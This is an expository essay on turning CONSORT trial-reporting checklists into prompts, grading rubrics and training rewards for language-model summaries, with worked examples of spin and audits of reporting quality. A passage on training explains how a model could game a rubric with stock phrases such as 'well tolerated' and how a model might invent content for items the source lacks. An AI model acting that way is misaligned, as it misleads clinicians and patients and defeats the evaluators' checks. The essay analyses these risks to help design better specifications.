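# Reporting checklists as behavioral specifications for faithful AI summaries

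## Reporting checklists and what makes a summary faithful

A reporting checklist lists the items that a research report must state so that readers can judge the research. The best known in medicine is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which covers randomized trials and dates from 1996. CONSORT for Abstracts, a shorter list from 2008, covers the abstract of a trial report, which is often the only part people read. Large language models now summarize the same trials for clinicians, students and the public. A developer might try giving the model CONSORT for Abstracts, since it already sets out what a short summary of a trial should contain.

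### The vocabulary of a trial

In a randomized trial, investigators randomly assign participants to two or more groups. One group gets the treatment being tested, another gets a placebo, usual care or a rival treatment, and the investigators compare the groups' outcomes. Without random assignment, doctors might steer healthier patients toward the new treatment, knowingly or not, and the comparison would reflect the patients' better health as much as the treatment's effect.

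Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008) took several of the model sentences in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* from the abstract of a trial in Senegal (Thiam and colleagues, 2007). The trial, run at 16 government district health centers, tested a strategy for helping tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment. Treatment succeeded for 682 of 778 patients (88%) in the intervention group and for 563 of 744 (76%) in the control group.

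Successful treatment was the primary outcome, the measure that investigators name in advance as the most important. Most trials have several outcomes, and authors who could choose among them afterwards might feature whichever came out best. The effect size compares the groups in one number. In Senegal it was an adjusted risk ratio of 1.18, which means success was about 18% more likely with the strategy. The 95% confidence interval, 1.03 to 1.34, shows how precise that estimate is. If the interval had included 1, meaning no difference, the result would have been statistically nonsignificant, or "null".

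Other terms describe safeguards against bias in a trial. Randomization needs an unpredictable sequence of assignments, usually generated by a computer. Allocation concealment hides that sequence from the staff who enroll patients, for instance with a central office or numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. Without it, a doctor who knew that the next patient would get the placebo could hold back someone she wanted treated. Blinding begins after assignment and keeps participants, caregivers or outcome assessors from learning who received what. Investigators can always conceal the allocation, but blinding is not always possible, since a surgeon knows which operation she performed. The phrase "double blind" is also vague. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of trial authors that found 18 different combinations of blinded groups across 200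 "double blind" trials.

The number randomized is the size of the trial, and subtracting the number analyzed gives the number of participants missing from the comparison. If the missing participants fared badly, the treatment looks better than it is. Harms are side effects and other unintended events. Registration is an entry in a public register, ideally made before the first patient enrolls, so readers can compare the reported outcomes with the planned ones.

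### CONSORT and its list for abstracts

Two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996, which was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The statistician Douglas Altman justified the effort by saying that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". For the latest revision, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 317 participants about proposed changes and then took the proposals to a meeting of 30 experts. They added seven items, including ones on data sharing and how investigators assessed harms. They also revised three items and deleted one. The resulting checklist has 30 items and is accompanied by a diagram of how participants moved through the trial.

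CONSORT is a minimum standard for reporting, and its developers warn against using it to measure a trial's quality. A report meets the blinding item if it states that patients, doctors and assessors all knew who received the drug, even if the lack of blinding seriously weakens the trial.

The 2008 list for abstracts came out of a similar process. Editors, clinicians and methodologists rated 27 candidate items over three rounds, and the developers settled the final list after a meeting of 26 people in Canada. They were concerned that health professionals in some parts of the world can easily get only the abstract and may base decisions about care on it. They found that 250 to 300 words were enough to cover every item. Because such an abstract is itself a summary of a longer text, this list suits a model that summarizes trials better than the main list does.

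In 2025, Hopewell and colleagues included an updated table of items for abstracts in their explanation of the main checklist. The table has 14 items, down from 17 in the 2008 list.

| Item | What the abstract should state (2025) | Change from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Specific objectives | Minor wording |
| Trial design | Type of design, and framework (for example, whether the aim is to show a treatment better than its rival or no worse) | Framework now in the item itself |
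| Participants | Eligibility criteria and settings | Minor wording |
| Interventions | Intervention and comparator intended for each group | Comparator now explicit |
| Outcome (methods) | Primary outcome or outcomes | "Clearly defined" dropped |
| Randomization | Method of allocating participants | None of substance |
| Blinding | Who was unaware of the assignments | Formerly "whether or not" participants, caregivers and assessors were |
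| Numbers randomized | Participants randomized to each group | None |
| Numbers analyzed | Participants analyzed in each group for the primary outcome | Primary outcome now explicit |
| Outcome (results) | For the primary outcome, a result for each group, the effect size and its precision | None |
| Harms | Important harms or unintended events for each group | "For each group" added |
| Conclusions | General interpretation of the results | None |
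| Registration | Name of register and trial number | None |
| Funding | Sources of funding | None of substance |

The three entries missing from the new table are recruitment status, author contact details for conference abstracts, and the word "randomized" in the title, which the main checklist covers in a separate item.

Both versions remain in use, so a prompt that names only "CONSORT for Abstracts" is ambiguous. In the 2025 statement, Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to keep using the existing extensions, including the one for abstracts, until an aligned update appears. *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts* (Tonkic, Rudan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly used the 2008 list to score 606 abstracts of trials on diabetic foot, which reported a median of 6 of the 17 items. The main checklist does not help in choosing between the versions. *Comparison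 of CONSORT 2025 and CONSORT 2010 checklists* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) shows that the 2010 wording referred authors to CONSORT for Abstracts and that the 2025 wording drops the reference.

A larger difficulty for anyone who wants to reuse the table is that much of the guidance is outside it. According to the explanatory text, an abstract should accurately reflect the full article and contain nothing that the article lacks. The 2008 explanation of the conclusions item adds that authors should balance benefits against harms and avoid over-generalization. None of this is in the table, where the entry for conclusions reads only "General interpretation of the results". A developer who copies just the table into a prompt therefore omits the sentences that deal most directly with accuracy. EQUATOR Network's *Structured Abstract*, a web page for authors, prints the 2025 table together with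 its explanation.

### Complete, faithful, true

Completeness is the share of checklist items that a text reports. Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source text in facts, scope and emphasis, whereas truth is agreement with the world. A summary can fall short on any one of these and still meet the other two.

A one-line summary of the Senegal trial might read, "In a cluster randomized trial at 16 health centers in Senegal, treatment succeeded more often with the adherence strategy." That is true and faithful, but it omits the numbers, the confidence interval, the harms and most of the other checklist items. Another summary might cover every item but add that tuberculosis spreads through the air, which the source doesn't mention. That summary would be complete and true, but the added sentence would have no basis in the source. If a printing error in the source had changed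 88% to 98%, a summary that covered every item and repeated the wrong figure would be complete and faithful but false.

Researchers on automatic summarization have long distinguished the last two qualities. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check the output of several early neural systems and found that all of them invented substantial amounts of content. Researchers still disagree about exactly where to draw the line, and the sentence about the air shows why. *Averaging Bias* (2026) contains a strict rule for a model that grades summaries: a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and when in doubt the grader should answer no. The added sentence fails this test. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a more graded scheme, in which a sentence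 counts as fabricated only if the source implies neither the sentence nor its negation, and the source combined with outside knowledge does not support it either. The added sentence is not fabricated under this definition, because outside knowledge supports it.

Checking claims against the source alone, rather than against both the source and the web, can change the result of a comparison between summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) normally verified each claim against both. When it used only the source, the comparison of human and model summaries reversed in the models' favor on one dataset, SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for a general audience. The human writers had added accurate background that the papers did not contain, while the models had kept closer to the text. Such background can help a lay reader, but it also carries a risk in a trial summary,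 because the reader cannot tell which sentences rest on the trial and may attribute all of them to it.

Scope is harder. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits details, since omissions are sensibly left to a separate measure of completeness. They also allow broader terms, provided that the sentence keeps the original information. That is probably harmless for a news story. But the Senegal trial enrolled patients older than 15 with newly diagnosed pulmonary tuberculosis, and a summary about "tuberculosis patients" includes children and people with a relapse. A definition of faithfulness for trial summaries has to include scope, because in medicine the limits of a finding are part of the finding.

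### Spin and overgeneralization

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, define it about as broadly, as any reporting practice that distorts interpretation in a favorable direction. Boutron and colleagues use a narrower definition, which applies to trials whose primary outcome was nonsignificant, and *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* lists the usual techniques. Authors focus on a secondary outcome or subgroup that did reach significance, treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent, or stress the benefit anyway, sometimes without mentioning the null result. Spin can be as mild as calling nonsignificant findings "encouraging", an example given in *Reporting of primary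 endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*. Boutron's definition covers such strategies "from whatever motive", so it applies to a language model whether or not the model has motives.

A summary overgeneralizes when its conclusion is broader than the one in the source text. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) look for three changes of wording, which the Senegal trial can illustrate. The source reports in the past tense that treatment succeeded for 88% of one group and 76% of the other. The summary "Adherence support improves tuberculosis treatment" makes two of the changes. It replaces the numbers with a generic claim, one about a whole category with no "many" or "most" to limit it, and it uses the present tense, as if the result held now and beyond the sample. The third change is to add a recommendation,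 such as "Clinics should adopt adherence support", which the investigators may have had reasons not to make.

Spin and overgeneralization can overlap. The classification in *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* counts inappropriate extrapolation as one kind of spin. But a reader finds spin by comparing a text with the trial's results, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee find overgeneralization by comparing a summary with its source text, and they leave open whether the source's own conclusions were warranted. So if an abstract calls a null result encouraging, a model that repeats the word is faithful to the abstract and has not overgeneralized, but it passes the spin on to its readers. The value of a faithful summary therefore depends heavily on whether the source text is the abstract or the full report, with its tables.

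### From checklist to specification

A behavioral specification is a written statement of what a model's output must and must not do, which people can use to check the output. AI developers now publish general specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. A reporting checklist would be a much narrower specification, for one task, and it can affect a model in three ways.

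The simplest way to use a checklist is to put its items into the prompt as instructions. The model receives the trial report along with, say, the 14 entries of the 2025 table and a request to cover each. This takes almost no work and leaves the model unchanged, but it includes no check that the summary complies.

A checklist can also serve as a rubric, a list with weights for scoring a finished text. A grader, human or model, decides for each item *i* whether the summary meets it and records *x*ᵢ = 1 or 0. With weights *w*ᵢ for the importance of the items, the score is

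score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

If all weights are equal and *x*ᵢ records only whether the item appears, the score measures only completeness. Tonkic and colleagues scored their abstracts this way, so 6 of 17 items gave a score of 35%. Such a score can be used to rank models or to decide which summaries need another draft. It measures faithfulness only if the grader also compares each statement with the source.

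The third use is as a reward in training. The model writes several summaries of the same trial, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that summaries like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Repeated over many trials, this can teach the model to follow the checklist without having it in the prompt. It can also teach the model to exploit gaps in the rubric. Suppose the grader awards the harms point for any sentence about side effects. A stock phrase about good tolerability then scores as well as the actual figures, and training will favor the phrase if it is easier to produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls.

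CONSORT's developers wrote it for people who had run a trial, knew what had happened in it and had to satisfy an editor. A language model has only the source text and what it learned in training. Whether a checklist made for trial authors can specify a faithful summary by a model, as instructions, rubric or reward, depends on what its items require and on what trial authors did once they had it. A writer can meet some items merely by stating something, while others require agreeing with the source or leaving a claim out.

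## What a checklist item can and cannot require

Checklist items fall into three kinds. A presence item requires the writer to state something, such as the number of patients randomized. An accuracy item also requires the statement to agree with the source text. An absence item requires the writer to leave something out, such as a claim of benefit from a null result. No kind is enough alone, since an abstract can meet every presence item with invented numbers, and even an empty one meets every absence item.

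Of the 17 items in the 2008 CONSORT for Abstracts checklist, 16 are presence items, meaning that each names a piece of information to report, from the word "randomized" in the title to the source of funding. The remaining item, on conclusions, is harder to classify.

A grader who sees only the abstract cannot tell whether the number of patients it gives is true, and will award the point either way. One could argue that all 16 items implicitly require the truth, since an author who gives a false number has not really reported the number, but this grader could not enforce that requirement. A grader who also has the source text can use the same item, without rewording it, to check accuracy.

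That conversion is easy for numbers and harder where an item involves judgment. The harms item covers "important" adverse events, but an abstract that lists headaches and omits heart attacks can still look complete. The primary outcome raises a similar problem, because a sentence that begins "The primary outcome was" meets the presence item whichever outcome follows. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) added an entry on changed outcomes to the main checklist because authors often analyzed outcomes they had not specified in advance and ignored ones they had.

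### The conclusions item

Taken literally, the entry "General interpretation of the results" allows any interpretation. The warning against over-generalization in the 2008 explanation would make it an absence item. Hopewell and colleagues also want conclusions "consistent with the results reported in the abstract", which would make it an accuracy item as well.

The main checklist has had the stricter wording since 2010, when Schulz and colleagues changed its entry to "Interpretation consistent with results, balancing benefits and harms". The CONSORT group was concerned that conclusions frequently misrepresented results and that authors ignored or played down harms, though it still wanted to leave authors some leeway. The 2025 checklist keeps this wording, but the 2025 table for abstracts still has the looser entry. EQUATOR Network's *29. Interpretation* illustrates the main checklist's entry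 with a malaria trial in pregnant women. The investigators reported both that a newer drug combination reduced infections and that the older one led to fewer adverse pregnancy outcomes, the primary endpoint.

Scorers can make the item stricter themselves. *Reporting quality of abstracts in phase III clinical trials of systemic therapy*, an audit of cancer trials, used its own scoring list, drawn up by a panel of five. The list required an abstract's conclusions to be consistent with its reported results.

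### Two versions of one abstract

A breast cancer trial published in 2002 shows how much the wording matters. Its investigators randomized 400 postmenopausal women with advanced disease to fulvestrant or anastrozole, two hormone treatments, and measured the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92 (95% CI 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43). The estimated rate was 8% lower with fulvestrant, but the data were compatible with anything from 26% lower to 14% higher. Despite this null result, the investigators concluded in the abstract that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole, with "efficacy end points slightly favoring" it.

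In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print this abstract beside a version without spin. The pair is one of 30 they used to test language models, which Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 study of human readers. The version without spin concludes that the treatment "was not more effective". Boutron and colleagues kept each rewritten abstract within 25 words of the original, so neither version has much more room to cover the checklist. They also removed titles, author names and registration numbers and replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B", which leaves 14 of the 17 items to score.

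| Item | What both versions contain | With spin | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial design | Parallel groups | 1 | 1 |
| Participants | Eligibility, but no settings | ½ | ½ |
| Interventions | Both treatments, under masked names | 1 | 1 |
| Objective | To compare efficacy and tolerability | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome (methods) | Time to progression, named as primary | 1 | 1 |
| Randomization | The word "randomized", but no method | 0 | 0 |
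| Blinding | "Double-blind", but not who was blinded | ½ | ½ |
| Numbers randomized | The total, but not the number per group | ½ | ½ |
| Trial status | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers analyzed | Nothing for the primary outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome (results) | Median per group, hazard ratio, confidence interval | 1 | 1 |
| Harms | "Both treatments were well tolerated" | 0 | 0 |
| Conclusions | An interpretation | 1 | 1 |
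| Funding | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7½** | **7½** |

Both versions score 54%. A grader who gives no half points gives each 6 of 14, or 43%. If the grader applies the 2008 explanation to the conclusions item, the version with spin loses one point and falls 7 percentage points behind. Naming the sponsor in that version could make up the difference.

The rewritten version also reports one more secondary outcome, time to treatment failure, which showed no significant difference, and gives the deaths in each group. Neither addition earns credit, because the outcome items cover only the primary outcome, although a lenient grader might count the deaths as harms.

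The conclusion with spin may be close to the truth. *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) combines this trial with a sister trial, for 851 patients in all, and reports a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.82 to 1.10). Fulvestrant is therefore unlikely to be much worse. The paper also calls it "at least as effective", but a nonsignificant difference cannot establish that. To show that a treatment is no worse than its rival, investigators set a noninferiority margin in advance, the largest shortfall they would accept, and check that the confidence interval stays within it. The abstract doesn't mention such a margin.

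The rewritten conclusion also has a fault, though a milder one. "Was not more effective" sounds like proof that fulvestrant has no advantage, but the interval reaches down to 0.74, so a considerable advantage is still possible. "The trial did not show a significant difference" would have been safer.

### Compound items and partial credit

All three half points in the table come from compound items, which combine several pieces of information. Schulz and colleagues describe how such items caused trouble in the main checklist. Many journals expect authors to enter the page where each item appears, and an author could enter a page for "eligibility and settings" after reporting only eligibility. The 2010 revision split that item in two. The list for abstracts still combines eligibility and settings, although the panel in the cancer audit scored them separately.

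The randomization item also combines two requirements, though less obviously. Hopewell and colleagues' example sentence covers both the computer-generated sequence and its concealment. They cite research suggesting that concealment does more to prevent selection bias, so an abstract that mentions only the sequence omits the more important part.

For the primary result, an abstract must give the outcome in each group, the effect size and its precision. Partial credit rewards a model for each of these it adds. Suppose a model writes only that median time to progression was 5.4 months with fulvestrant and 3.4 months with anastrozole. If the grader gives credit only when all three are present, this summary scores zero, the same as one with no result, and training would not favor it over that one. If a lenient grader gives it full marks, training would not favor adding the effect size and precision.

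However, the parts should not necessarily count equally. The medians alone suggest that fulvestrant holds the cancer back for two extra months, and a reader needs the confidence interval to see that the difference could be due to chance. A developer might give no credit for the group results unless the summary also reports the interval.

### The arithmetic of full compliance

Even a writer who rarely slips will often miss something. If a summary meets each of *n* items with probability *p*, and the items are independent, it meets all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For 17 items:

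0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42 and 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84.

A model that meets each item 95% of the time produces a fully compliant summary only about 42% of the time, although its average score is 95%. To produce fully compliant summaries 95% of the time, it would have to meet each item about 99.7% of the time.

The result also depends on how finely the list is divided. Splitting the items on participants, randomization and registration into two parts each, and those on blinding and the primary result into three each, turns 17 items into 24. With 95% compliance on each item, full compliance then falls to 29%.

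The formula assumes that items fail independently, which is a simplification. A careless writer tends to miss several items at once, so failures cluster in the same summaries, and more summaries are complete than the formula predicts. A tight word limit can have the opposite effect, because a sentence about funding may displace one about harms. If each item is met in 95% of summaries, the share of complete summaries could be as low as 15%, if no summary misses more than one item, or as high as 95%, if all the failures fall in the same summaries.

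Items also differ in difficulty. When 16 items are each satisfied 99% of the time and one is satisfied 31% of the time, the average is still 95%, but only 26% of summaries would satisfy all 17 if the items were independent.

### Word limits and silent sources

Many journals limit abstracts to 250 words because MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, used to cut off anything longer. Hopewell and colleagues point out, though, that MEDLINE has accepted more than 1,000 words since 2000. *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal*, a guide for trial authors, still treats word limits as a challenge. *Methods and results used in the development of a consensus-driven extension* reports that new abstract items in the CONSORT extension for trials based on routinely collected data were kept to a minimum because of word limits.

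A limit of 250 words allows about 15 words per item, but the 2008 model sentences for eligibility and settings alone take 36. A 100-word summary for patients would have 6 words per item. Such tight limits make stock phrases more attractive. "Both treatments were well tolerated" takes five words, while the 2008 model sentence for harms, with rates for four side effects in each group, takes 31. For very short summaries, a developer would do better to choose a few items than to demand all of them, although absence items add no words.

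A different conflict arises when the source text lacks the information an item requires. In the 2025 statement, Hopewell and colleagues encourage trial authors "to acknowledge if something was not done", and under the 2008 guidance, they should state explicitly if no important adverse events occurred. A model summarizing an abstract that doesn't mention harms cannot follow that advice, because writing that no important adverse events occurred would be inventing a safety finding.

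Schulz and colleagues saw a similar danger with human authors, some of whom might "report fictitiously" whatever the guideline suggested. When a prompt lists 17 items and the source covers only ten, a model may likewise invent content for the other seven.

The remedy is a "not reported" rule. If the source text gives the information, the summary must give it correctly. If the source states that something was not done, the summary must say so. If the source does not report the item, the summary must say that and must not supply an answer. For the breast cancer abstract, one sentence is enough: "The abstract does not report the settings, the method of allocation or the funding." The sentence should name the abstract because the full report may well contain all three.

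A grader must check claims of silence against the source as well. Otherwise "not reported" becomes the cheapest way to meet any item.

Some information that an abstract leaves out can be calculated from what it reports. The rewritten breast cancer abstract never states the size of each group, but it reports 73 deaths (35.4%) with one treatment and 65 (33.5%) with the other, which implies groups of 206 and 194. A later review, *Fulvestrant in the treatment of hormone receptor‐positive/human epidermal growth factor receptor 2‐negative advanced breast cancer*, gives the same group sizes. A summary can reasonably include such figures if it marks them as calculated.

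### The reply that a checklist serves critical readers

Defenders of CONSORT can reply that these criticisms fault the checklist for not doing something it was never meant to do. Schulz and colleagues wanted investigators to state clearly what they did, and left readers to judge it. To guard against fictitious reporting, they relied on editors and reviewers, who could consult protocols, trial registers and regulatory agencies' websites.

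The breast cancer abstract supports this reply. It contains the hazard ratio, the confidence interval and the P value, which are enough for a trained reader to see that the conclusion goes too far. If the abstract had omitted them, the spin would have been much harder to detect. Presence items are therefore worth keeping in any specification for summaries.

But the reply holds only for readers who can and will interpret a confidence interval. Many people ask a model for a summary because they can't or don't want to read the trial that way. They mostly take away the conclusion, so someone has to check it before they see it.

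### Four illustrative items

The four items below show how a developer could add such a check. They are illustrations for the breast cancer example and do not come from CONSORT. The scores are for a grader who has the full trial report.

| Kind | Illustrative item | With spin | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The conclusion describes the primary outcome in words that fit its effect size and confidence interval. | 0 | 1 |
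| Accuracy | If the summary gives results for secondary outcomes, it covers all those listed in the source, significant or not. | 0 | 1 |
| Absence | The summary does not call a treatment equal to another, or at least as good, unless the source gives a margin and the result lies within it. | 0 | 1 |
| Absence | If the primary outcome is null, the conclusion does not suggest a benefit on the basis of other outcomes. | 0 | 1 |

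With these items added, the version with spin scores 7½ of 18 (42%) and the rewritten version scores 11½ (64%). The rewritten version gets its first point only if the grader accepts "not more effective" as describing a null result, so the item would need examples of acceptable wording. The version with spin loses a point under two items for the same phrase, "at least as effective", and a developer could correct this double penalty with weights.

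The item on secondary outcomes requires the full report, because the abstract with spin never mentions time to treatment failure. Both absence items also work when a model has only that abstract to summarize, because the abstract includes the null result and no margin.

The wide gap is unsurprising because the items target faults already found in this abstract, and other abstracts have different ones. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* also counts it as spin when authors blame a null result on the trial's design, which none of the four items would catch. An absence item rules out only the kinds of claim its author anticipated. An accuracy item can cover unforeseen claims, but it relies more on the grader's judgment.

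## Audits of completeness and spin in published papers

Trial authors have had CONSORT since 1996, and researchers have been checking papers against it for almost as long. In an audit, researchers take a set of published reports and mark which checklist items each one contains. In some audits, they also look for spin. An audit can cover thousands of papers, but researchers only observe what authors have already done, so when reporting improves, it is often unclear whether the checklist was responsible.

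### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The broadest synthesis of the older audits is a review for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research. In *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 audits of 16,604 trials. Their main comparison used 29 of these audits to compare journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not on 27 measures: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four separate questions about blinding, and a total score.

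Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five differences were significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. One was the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals. The other four appear below, with two items that showed no advantage.

| Item | Reporting in endorsing journals relative to others (99% CI) |
|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) |
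| How authors chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) |
| Generating the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) |
| Background and rationale | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) |
| Interventions | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) |
| Eligibility of participants | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) |

In endorsing journals, 45% of trials adequately described allocation concealment, compared with 22% in other journals. The difference is large, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still left readers unable to tell whether staff could foresee the next assignment. Some of the ratios may be small because nearly all papers already described the item. If 95% of papers do so, no policy can raise the figure by more than about 5%.

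A ceiling effect probably also explains the result for interpretation, the item closest to faithfulness. Turner and colleagues compared nearly 8,000 trials from before and after CONSORT was published and found a ratio of 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) for this item. An interval that narrow suggests that auditors gave almost every report credit in both periods. The item was probably too easy to meet, since the audits of spin make it hard to believe that authors were already interpreting their results well.

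Two weaknesses could bias the comparison between journals in opposite directions. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and they could not find out which editors checked. They believe they therefore underestimated what CONSORT can do. But journals choose whether to endorse, and those that do may already have stricter editors and more careful authors, which would make CONSORT look more effective than it is. Fewer than 8% of the audit reports adjusted for any such difference, and only randomized tests of enforcement can remove this problem. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), a shorter version of the review, also discloses a conflict of interest, since three of its five authors lead the CONSORT Group.

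### Abstracts before and after 2008

Two audits compared abstracts published before and after the 2008 checklist. *Reporting of critical care trial abstracts* (Kuriyama, Takahashi and Nakayama, 2017) covered four leading critical care journals, with 185 abstracts from 2006–2007 and 166 from 2011–2012. *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials* (Speich, Mc Cord and colleagues, 2019) covered five leading surgical journals, with 192 abstracts from 2005–2007 and 164 from 2014–2016. The table gives the percentage of abstracts that adequately reported each item.

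| Item | Critical care, before → after | Surgery, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 97.3 → 97.0 | 97.9 → 98.8 |
| Objective | 93.5 → 95.2 | 77.1 → 93.3 |
| Interventions | 92.4 → 81.9 | 84.9 → 92.1 |
| "Randomized" in the title | 32.4 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 93.9 |
| Trial design | 22.7 → 16.3 | 67.7 → 81.1 |
| Primary outcome (methods) | 31.4 → 49.4 | 28.1 → 61.6 |
| Primary outcome (results) | 4.9 → 16.9 | 22.4 → 51.8 |
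| Registration | 13.5 → 42.2 | 2.1 → 46.3 |
| Harms | 11.9 → 27.7 | 57.3 → 65.2 |
| Numbers randomized | 41.6 → 37.4 | 52.1 → 59.2 |
| Participants | 41.1 → 44.0 | 10.9 → 20.7 |
| Numbers analyzed | 4.3 → 8.4 | 19.8 → 31.1 |
| Funding | 1.6 → 13.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Blinding | 3.2 → 4.2 | 9.9 → 13.4 |
| Method of randomization | 1.1 → 1.8 | 0.5 → 2.4 |

Surgical abstracts reported an average of 6.1 of these 15 items at first and 8.1 later. Reporting of registration increased the most, while reporting of the randomization method barely changed.

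From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in member journals, so more authors had a registration number to report. None of the four critical care journals had endorsed the abstract checklist when Kuriyama and colleagues wrote, which also makes it harder to credit the checklist with the whole rise.

A single journal seems to account for the funding figures in critical care. The percentages by journal imply that 22 of the 23 later abstracts that named a funder appeared in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*, where the share naming one rose from none to 49%. A change in that journal's format would explain this better than a change in authors' habits.

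Kuriyama and colleagues could not explain why reporting of interventions fell. The fall was significant only in the two journals with the tightest word limit, 250 words. Reporting hardly changed in the other two, which allowed 300 and 350 words. The new items may have displaced old ones where space was short, but four journals are too few to establish that.

Speich and colleagues plotted the average score by year to try to rule out a general trend toward better reporting. They saw no steady climb and took this as a sign that the checklist had made the difference. This test is weak because a gradual improvement would be easy to miss with only around 60 abstracts a year. If the gain of two items had been spread evenly over the nine years between the midpoints of the two periods, scores would have risen by about 0.2 items a year, or 0.4 between the first and last year of each period. A better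 design is an interrupted time series, in which researchers project the earlier trend forward and look for a break when a policy begins. Kuriyama and colleagues cite one such study of major general medical journals, in which reporting improved after journals implemented the abstract checklist.

The near-perfect scores for conclusions depend on how auditors read the item. In *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials*, only 13% of the 24 abstracts on gum treatment and cardiovascular disease earned the point. Kuriyama and colleagues also cite an audit of leading general medical journals in which 22% earned it in 2007 and 26% in 2012. Authors in the most selective journals probably don't write conclusions so much worse than surgeons do. More likely, some auditors took the item literally and others applied the stricter reading.

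A recent audit suggests that the pattern has lasted. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to score 651 surgical abstracts from 2005–2025 on a 25-point scale derived from CONSORT. The abstracts averaged 9.1 points, or 36%. They received 71% of the available points for objectives, 13% for randomization and concealment, 11% for blinding and 1% for funding. The order of these items is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the model's agreement with experts on 20 test abstracts was only moderate to good. The score for identifying the trial as randomized in the title was 23%, far below the 94% in Speich and colleagues' later sample, and differences between journals may not explain the whole gap.

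### An audit of 21,041 trials

Human auditors rarely check more than a few hundred papers. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 21,041 open-access trial reports from 1966 to 2024 against the main CONSORT checklist. The model received the full article with one checklist item at a time, and had to give its reasoning, decide whether the article met the item, and rate its confidence.

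Srinivasan and colleagues first tested the model on 50 trial reports in which annotators had marked the sentences that address each item. When the model marked an item as met, it was right 97% of the time (its precision). But it recognized only 77% of the items that were present (its recall), so a paper that reported 20 items would have received credit for about 15. To reduce such errors, the researchers kept only the decisions that the model rated as high-confidence, about 91% of them. On the test set, 92% of the decisions they kept were correct.

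Four reviewers also checked 2,210 of the model's decisions on 70 articles from the large collection and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. The published figure of 92% agreement with experts counts the partly correct decisions as agreement. The reviewers saw the model's decisions and explanations before judging them, which may have inclined them to agree. Two reviewers separately assessed ten of the articles, and their agreement with each other was substantial (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

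Two kinds of error stood out. The model sometimes inferred a trial's location from the authors' affiliations, filling in an item that the paper had left blank. It also marked items as missing when there was nothing to report, such as early stopping in a trial that ran to its planned end. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items for this reason and acknowledge that this probably makes the model's overall performance look somewhat better than it was.

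On the remaining items, average compliance was 27% in reports from 1966–1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% since 2010. The rise from 27% to 34% makes it harder to credit CONSORT for the improvement, because CONSORT did not exist until 1996. Reporting may already have been improving, or the mix of open-access papers may have changed.

Across all years, 96% of reports gave the scientific background and 89% the objectives. Only 16% described the mechanism of allocation concealment, 7.5% the randomization procedures, 2.2% where to find the protocol and 1.6% how far the results might apply to other patients. These figures include decades of papers written when there was no checklist to follow, and the model's tendency to overlook items may have lowered them further. Still, human auditors find largely the same items missing.

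### What authors supply and what they leave out

High scores for reporting the objective, treatment and conclusion are weak evidence of the checklist's effect, because a paper would hardly make sense without these items and authors would include them anyway. The clearest gains since 2008 are in registration and in naming and reporting the primary outcome. A registration number takes only a few words, and an editor can quickly see whether it is there.

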